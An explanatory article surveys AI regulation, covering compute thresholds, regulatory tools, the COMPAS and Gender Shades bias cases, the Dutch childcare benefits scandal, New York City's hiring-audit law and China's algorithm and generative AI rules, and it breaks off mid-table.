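# Regulation of artificial intelligence: why governments began writing AI rules in the 2020s and how their approaches differ

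## What AI regulation is and what tools governments have

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of public rules on how organisations may build, sell and use AI, together with the agencies and courts that apply those rules. Until about 2020, governments mostly published voluntary principles. Since then, the European Union (EU), China and several American states have passed binding rules, while other countries rely mainly on existing regulators. The EU sorts AI systems largely by how much harm they could do, China has written separate rules for different kinds of service, and some American state laws apply only to developers of the largest models.

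Lawyers call a rule hard law if a court or regulator can enforce it. Soft law covers principles, codes and pledges that nobody can legally force a company to follow. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most public initiatives on AI around the world have been soft, and that the EU chose binding rules instead. The two categories can overlap. For example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes guidelines that don't bind companies, but it has said it will base its enforcement on them.

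### Systems, models and training compute

Legislators first have to decide what counts as AI. They often start from the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, which revised it in 2023. The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, which can affect physical or virtual environments. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53* (2025), shows that California's legislators used nearly the same words two years later in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), their law on the most capable models. The definition is broad enough to include both a spam filter that learns from old emails to recognize junk and older software that reasons from rules people wrote by hand. The OECD accepts that laws on particular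 uses may need narrower criteria.

An AI system contains a model, the component that turns inputs into outputs. A hiring tool, for example, is a system that includes a model that scores applicants, a screen for the recruiter, a store of CVs and perhaps a cut-off score. The model contains parameters, which are numbers that determine what output it produces from an input, and training is the automated process of adjusting them using examples. For a language model, the examples are text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model is trained to predict the next token. A system usually involves two organisations, a provider that develops or sells it and a deployer that uses it on people. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

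A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The same language model may draft letters, write code and summarise contracts. Such a model is hard to regulate by use because the company that trains it cannot know everything its customers will do with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rule of thumb because the Commission considered a precise list of qualifying tasks unfeasible. A model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model that took ten times as many operations to train but can only transcribe speech.

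That count of operations is the training compute. Lawmakers write it as a power of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from two quantities that it has to choose anyway:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, uses 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, uses about twice as many, or 4. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models improve with scale, uses the same breakdown. The formula leaves out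 some work that depends on how much text the model reads at once, but this is a small share of the total for large models. It also fits only dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists the same figure for Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta. Now keep the tokens and raise the parameters to 400 billion:

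C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The larger model exceeds 10^25, the threshold above which EU law presumes a risk of large-scale harm, while the smaller one falls below it. Neither reaches the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, which would take almost three times as much computation as the larger model used. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not move either model across the EU threshold.

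Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In the Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, that is about 10^23 operations.

Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a stand-in for that. The Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy". The formula gives the same total for a large model trained on little text as for a small model trained on a lot, a trade-off that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) spells out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data or a better design can also make a model more capable with no extra computation.

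When a model is distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of another model, regulators must decide whether to count the computation that trained the "parent" model. The Commission's guidelines exclude it, while *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for strict limits on advanced AI, would include it. The same small model could therefore be above or below a computation threshold, depending on which method a government adopts. Governments also mostly rely on the totals that developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime has set up an independent technical check on these figures.

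A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will have passed 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports criticism from Hooker, who questions whether compute tracks risk and warns that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter, an easy way for regulators to identify which models they should then examine directly.

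### The tools

The bluntest tool is a ban. In July 2026 the EU outlawed AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law if its system is meant to make such images, or if the system foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose.

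A licensing requirement makes an activity, such as selling a new medicine, illegal until an authority permits it. Licensing the training of large models is still a proposal in the United States. The version in *Keep the Future Human* would begin with a federal register of every training run above 10^25 operations.

In pre-release testing, a government or another outside body examines a model before the public can use it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

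Disclosure duties require a developer to publish facts about its product without restricting the product itself. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report with each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Audits add a check by an outside party. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they use third parties to assess the gravest risks and to publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require an auditor's approval before release.

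Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a faulty diagnostic system misses a tumour, the patient may be able to sue the hospital or the software company, and the prospect of paying damages gives both a reason to take care beforehand. SB 53 imposes no "downstream liability" on developers, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

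The last tool is the voluntary code, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Providers that sign it can use it to help show that they comply with the binding law, and may face lower fines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Providers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in their own way and should expect more scrutiny. Much of the incentive to sign therefore comes from the binding law, and the EU has begun using its powers under that law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to providers to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect.

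Bans, licences and pre-release tests apply before harm occurs. They can prevent damage that no court could undo, but legislators have to guess at the risks, and developers of harmless systems pay compliance costs along with developers of dangerous ones. Liability applies after harm occurs, so courts can work from known facts. But victims have to discover and prove that an AI system caused the harm, and damages are of little use when the harm is larger than any company could pay for.

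Governments also choose how widely a rule applies. Horizontal rules put AI in all sectors under one law, while sectoral rules treat medicine, finance and other fields separately. A horizontal law leaves fewer gaps but overlaps with existing rules. The EU's AI Act is horizontal, and its legislators had to deal with that overlap in 2026. The Commission may now limit the Act's matching requirements where product-safety law already gives equal protection. The Act is also risk-based, so its rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on some systems and leaves systems with little or no risk unregulated.

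### The case for rules and the problem of timing

The usual economic case for regulation starts with harm to people outside a transaction. When an employer buys a hiring tool, the employer and the vendor agree on a price, but the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects have no say in the deal. The same is true, on a larger scale, of the victims of a cyberattack that a criminal carried out using an AI model.

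Buyers often cannot judge the quality of an AI system. A hospital, for example, cannot tell from a demonstration whether a diagnostic system works equally well on all its patients. Sometimes the developer does not know either. The OECD notes that when a system learns its objectives from training data, the engineer may not know what they are, and that if a system keeps learning after it is sold, assurances that were accurate at the time of sale can become invalid. If customers cannot tell a careful product from a careless one, they will not pay extra for care, and careful firms will lose business. This is an argument that markets can fail, but whether a given law does better is a separate question that depends a good deal on when the law is introduced.

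The standard reference on timing is the British historian of science David Collingridge, who wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the first half of this Collingridge dilemma arises because a young technology is still changing and its effects show only once people use it widely. For example, nobody has good data on whom a hiring tool rejects in its first year. The data exist ten years later, but by then employers may have dismissed their recruiters and rebuilt their procedures around the tool.

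Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse. Developers revise AI quickly and its workings are opaque, so its effects are harder to foresee. It also spreads across many sectors at once, and failures in one can cascade into others, which makes it harder to control later.

A related difficulty is the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma, because even a parliament that could legislate overnight would not know what to write in a technology's first year. The Technology Liberation Front, however, treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem. Delay is not always a failure, since regulators often wait until they have a clearer view, as the American Academy of Actuaries observes in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged*.

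The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to show providers of high-risk systems (those for listed uses such as hiring, or those inside regulated products) how to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Legislators meanwhile postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

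One answer to the Collingridge dilemma is the precautionary principle, which requires developers to prove a technology safe before deploying it. The American Academy of Actuaries calls it a "suitable antidote" because it imposes control early, when control is easy. Critics object that it deters innovation. It also restricts trial and error, which is how people learn much of what a technology does.

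A milder answer is to write laws that officials can adjust. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself as technology develops. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Advocates of soft law argue that a ministry or an industry group can write a code in months and rewrite it when the technology changes, without waiting for a parliament. The weakness is enforcement, since a company that breaks a pledge may face criticism but not a fine. California's legislators gave this as a reason for SB 53. In the law's opening findings, as reproduced by AGORA, they acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily published safety frameworks, which are documents on how they assess and limit severe risks. But they found that not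 all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so the law made reporting compulsory. The legislators were justifying their own bill, but a voluntary scheme cannot fix the problem they described, because the developers least willing to report can decline to do so.

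## 2016 to 2022: harm from automated decisions and the first ethics principles

The harms that first led governments towards AI rules were mostly unintended. Courts, tax offices and employers had bought or built software to speed up routine decisions, and from 2016 journalists and researchers began to measure whom its errors harmed. Some of these systems were basic statistical formulas, far simpler than a chatbot.

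### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software converts the answers into a score from 1 to 10. The best-known test of it is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters chose Broward County, Florida, where judges used the score mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a defendant as a re-offender if a new offence led to an arrest within two years, and they counted scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

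The comparison of errors covered 7,214 defendants, most of them black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not re-offend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who re-offended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who re-offended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the shares wrongly rated high risk fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them rose to about three to one.

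Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied in July 2016 with its own analysis, based on the kind of comparison in the last row. The company argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everybody, because a judge sees the score without knowing whether the defendant will re-offend. COMPAS did reasonably well by that test, since black and white defendants with higher-risk ratings re-offended at similar rates. Northpointe attributed the gap in false alarms to the higher re-offending rate among black defendants in the data.

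The data have faults that affect both arguments. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, and if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the re-offending rates in the first row are skewed. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that a processing error had also left too many re-offenders in the two-year data. This error inflates the re-offending rates but has little effect on ProPublica's main finding, the gap in false alarms.

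### Why one score cannot meet every test of fairness

Both sides had their arithmetic right. They were using different definitions of fairness, and a small example shows why the two conflict.

Take two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people will re-offend, and in group B, 30 will. These proportions are the groups' base rates. A score sorts everyone into high or low risk, and it is calibrated, which means that a rating corresponds to the same re-offending rate in both groups. Suppose that 60% of people with a high rating re-offend, and 20% of people with a low one. Only one division of each group fits those figures:

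| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 75 people: 45 re-offend, 30 do not | 25 people: 15 re-offend, 10 do not |
| Low rating | 25 people: 5 re-offend, 20 do not | 75 people: 15 re-offend, 60 do not |
| False-positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who get a high rating among those who will not re-offend. It is four times as high in group A as in the other group, although people with the same level of risk get the same score in both groups.

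If a law required equal false-positive rates, a court would have to move about 57 of group A's 75 high-risk people into the low-risk category to bring the group's rate down to 14%. The score does not distinguish among the 75, so the court would have to pick at random, and about 34 of the 57 would re-offend. Group A's low-risk category would then hold 82 people, of whom 39 would re-offend. A "low risk" rating would mean a nearly one-in-two chance of re-offending for group A and a one-in-five chance for group B, so a judge could not interpret it without knowing the defendant's group.

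The conflict follows from how the rates are defined:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of people rated high who re-offend, and FNR is the share of re-offenders rated low. The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6 for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.14 for group B. Two groups with the same PPV and FNR but different base rates must have different false-positive rates.

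A score with many levels gives its designer more options, and the designer can sometimes equalise one kind of error across groups by letting the other kind differ. According to *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), a calibrated score cannot also have equal averages across groups for both re-offenders and non-re-offenders, unless the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. When base rates differ, calibration also conflicts with statistical parity, which requires the two groups as a whole to have equal average scores.

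A rule against bias therefore needs to define the word, because a vendor can satisfy one definition and fail another. If the law doesn't choose a definition, that choice falls to a court or the vendor. The choice is partly about who should bear the errors, since a false positive may keep a harmless person in jail and a false negative may release someone who goes on to hurt somebody. Removing race from the inputs does not avoid the problem, which arose with COMPAS even though its questionnaire doesn't ask about race.

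Calibration alone is also too weak a test of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a lender that scores applicants only by postcode. If black applicants tend to live in postcodes with high default rates, and black and white neighbours default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. But because the lender ignores income and credit history, it will turn away reliable black borrowers whom better data would have identified.

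### Gender Shades

Some of the errors in the COMPAS case were unavoidable, and people argued about how to distribute them. In the next well-known case, companies could reduce the errors by improving their products. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female.

They first checked two existing collections of test photographs and found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. A program could fail often on darker faces and still score well on such a test. So they assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers grouped the three lighter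 types and the three darker ones. These were the error rates:

| | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The programs' error rates for all faces were between 6% and 12%, but two of the programs failed on about one in three darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin type, error rates in two programs reached 46.5% and 46.8%, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, close to the 50% that guessing would have produced.

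Photo quality was one possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and showed a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and every one of Microsoft's errors there was on a darker-skinned woman. Many later accounts overstate the test's scope. It measured how well software guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from matching a suspect's face to a police database.

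IBM told MIT News that it had a new model, trained on a more balanced set of half a million images, and the other two companies also released more accurate versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported a follow-up test that added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. Their programs misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Bad publicity seems to have pushed the companies that received it to improve, but their competitors had made less progress.

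### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the state itself caused much greater harm. The government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for poor families. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model was partly self-learning, used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input, and gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores.

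A high score led the authority to suspend a family's payments and pass the file to an official. The official could not see which information had produced the score, and parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. The authority could demand back everything it had paid over a missing signature, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. If someone labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the family was then barred from repaying in instalments. Poor families owed the most because they had received the most. Some lost their homes. By 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and in January of that year the cabinet resigned.

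The scoring system helped officials decide whom to investigate, but it was the repayment rules that ruined people. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and lists harsh laws, rigid interpretation and ignored warnings among the other causes. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Under fairer repayment rules, a discriminatory score would still have sent more foreigners' files for review, but a missing signature would not have bankrupted them.

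Existing law already prohibited part of this. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, and the authority's chairman cited the case as an example of how an algorithm can violate the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the regulator objected to the use of nationality data in the automatic risk system and to records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the tax office should have deleted by January 2014. Those records still covered more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The fine came eight years after the model went into use. Amnesty International asked for earlier checks, including a compulsory human rights assessment before an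 agency deploys such a system and a public register of systems in use.

### Eighty-four sets of principles

By the time the Dutch cabinet fell, governments, companies and professional bodies had written many documents on how to avoid such failures. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 of them in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), most published after 2016. Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73 of the 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The OECD's 2019 principles, which dozens of governments endorsed, cover similar themes.

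Some of the agreement was only in the wording. Jobin and her colleagues found that the documents differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, Northpointe and its critics could all have signed a commitment to fairness without changing their positions.

Critics also doubted that principles changed what developers did. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which also rests on a few broad principles. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and can lose their licence for acting against it. AI developers have no such licence, and they answer to employers and customers whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems judge.

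Some experimental evidence supports this doubt. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of workplace dilemmas, and asked some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The code made no statistically significant difference to their answers. The experiment concerned software in general rather than AI, and a questionnaire is a weak test of a code that an employer builds into its reviews. But many of the 84 guidelines were only text for developers to read. They probably had a more lasting effect on legislators, who used the same vocabulary when they began to write binding rules, as in the EU's 2021 proposal.

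### What European law already required

The EU had a binding rule on automated decisions before most of those guidelines existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

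The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, face tighter limits. Other articles require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

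Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A judge who reads a COMPAS score still makes the decision, and Dutch officials reviewed the files that the model selected. An organisation could argue that Article 22 did not cover such arrangements, even if the human rarely disagreed with the software. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to sign a contract.

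Article 22 also addresses only individual decisions. A rejected applicant can ask for a human to review the decision but cannot tell whether the software rejects women more often than men, because that pattern appears only in data about many applicants. The article does not require organisations to compile such data.

### New York City's bias audits

New York's city council tried to make employers produce that evidence with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

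The main measure in an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, which gives 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these.

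Federal agencies have long treated a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though the figure could help a rejected applicant who sues under other laws.

The ratio measures something close to statistical parity, not accuracy. If an employer used the calibrated score from the earlier example and selected only people with a low rating, it would select 25% of group A and 75% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.33. A tool that selected people at random would have a ratio close to 1.

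Pooling data can also hide differences in selection rates. City guidance lets auditors combine data from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's sample calculation also appears to merge different positions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool picks 50 men and 30 women for the first, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. The impact ratio is 0.6 for each job, but the merged ratio is 1 because the tool picked 80 men and 80 women overall.

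*Null Compliance* (2024) reported the first large check on compliance, made a few months after the law took effect. In it, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about shops or warehouses. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

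The roughly 95% of employers with no posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one of them may need an audit, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, may never have heard of the law or may be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

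The evidence supports more than one of these explanations. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. They also said many tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule, whereas only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Selective publication would explain that difference. A company's lawyers might well prefer to risk a city fine than to give evidence to people who could sue for discrimination.

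Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This looks worse than the earlier count but is compatible with it, since one audit contains many ratios. They were more worried about the quality of the data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group the auditor was measuring, which is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants. Some auditors had tested tools on applicant scores from a random number generator.

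The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has powers that students and academics lack, but it made little use of them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's auditors made test complaint calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so they were probably among the more careful companies.

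The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits that the law requires.) But few people complain about software that they do not know an employer has used. *Null Compliance* had faulted the law for giving the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller found that the law does allow such investigations, and the department's reply suggests that a lack of money constrained it more than the law did. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

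Even with better enforcement, the city would not know how many employers use these tools. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits in a central public register, which would make the existing reports easier to find. To find out why other employers have no report, the city would also need each employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and, if it considers the software exempt, to explain why.

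## 2021 onward: China's rules for algorithms and generated content

China has had a national register of algorithms since March 2022, and a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually also has to join a second list. The government regulated one kind of service at a time, beginning with draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021.

The main rule-maker is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which also oversees online censorship. It issues most of its AI rules jointly with other ministries. These rules rank below the legislature's statutes but are hard law, since officials can order a company to suspend a service. Ministries can also write them quickly. The CAC and its partners took three months to finalize their draft rules on generative AI, and three and a half months to finalize those on AI companions.

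Two Chinese legal scholars defended this method in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argued that targeted rules should come first because industries use AI in such different ways that a single law would be too general to help. The drawback is that one product can fall under several sets of rules. A companion app must comply with four overlapping sets, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

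### The measures in order

| In force | Rules on | What they cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Feeds, rankings, search results, software that dispatches couriers | File the algorithm, let users switch off personalisation |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis" | Synthetic or altered text, images, audio and video | Label the content, verify users' identities |
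| August 2023 | Generative AI | Public services that generate content | Use lawful training data, moderate output, pass a security assessment |
| September 2025 | Labels | Generated content and the platforms that carry it | Add a visible label and a hidden one |
| January 2026 | Cybersecurity (amended statute) | AI in general | No new duties for companies |
| July 2026 | Companion services | AI that offers continuing emotional interaction | Limit dependence, protect minors, assess safety |

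The recommendation rules address common complaints about internet companies. An app company may not use a customer's data to charge that person an unreasonably higher price, and a delivery platform must protect couriers' pay and rest when its software assigns orders. Platforms must also show content with "mainstream values" on their home pages and lists of trending topics.

A provider must file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", roughly meaning that people could use it to spread views or organise. Within ten working days of launch, the provider tells the CAC what type of algorithm it uses and where, and submits a self-assessment of its risks. The public can see part of the filing.

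The deep synthesis rules took effect six weeks after ChatGPT's release, but officials wrote them with face-swapping and voice-cloning apps in mind. An app that edits someone's face or voice must prompt the user to get that person's consent.

The 2025 rules made labelling much more specific. The company that generates a picture must put a visible mark on it and write its name or code into the file's metadata, the data about a file that viewers don't normally see. A social media platform then checks the metadata of what its users upload. It marks a post as AI-generated if it finds the hidden label, or as suspected if it finds only technical traces of generation. Platforms look for these traces because anyone can strip metadata by taking a screenshot. Labelling requirements helped drive tougher enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

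The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table. Its new clause commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats the clause as a sign of continued political attention, which seems right, since it places no obligations on companies.

### Launching a public chatbot

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's generative AI rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a language model and let its own staff use it without filing anything. It needs a security assessment and a filing before it opens a general chatbot to the public.

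TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the practical tests in February 2024. They begin with the training data. The company samples each source before collecting from it, and drops the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Later, reviewers read at least 4,000 items from the assembled data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

Next the company tests what the model writes. It compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90%. It also prepares two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. In a sample of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and may refuse no more than 15 from the second. Without the second set, a model that refused everything would pass. The second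 set has to include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the chatbot has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept.

The company submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, and the national office publishes the names of services that complete the process. The Chinese term for this filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Companies file recommendation algorithms after launch, but they file chatbots before launch and officials can delay the filing, so the chatbot process works much more like a licence.

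A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model follows an easier process. It registers the app with the local office, and the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps or features had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026) put the number of filed services at 988 in July, so it rose by about a quarter in four months. The procedure evidently doesn't keep many products off the market, although the regulator's notice omits the number of applications that failed or that companies withdrew.

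### What the regulator relaxed in 2023

The first version of the generative AI rules, from April 2023, was a good deal harsher than the one that took effect:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
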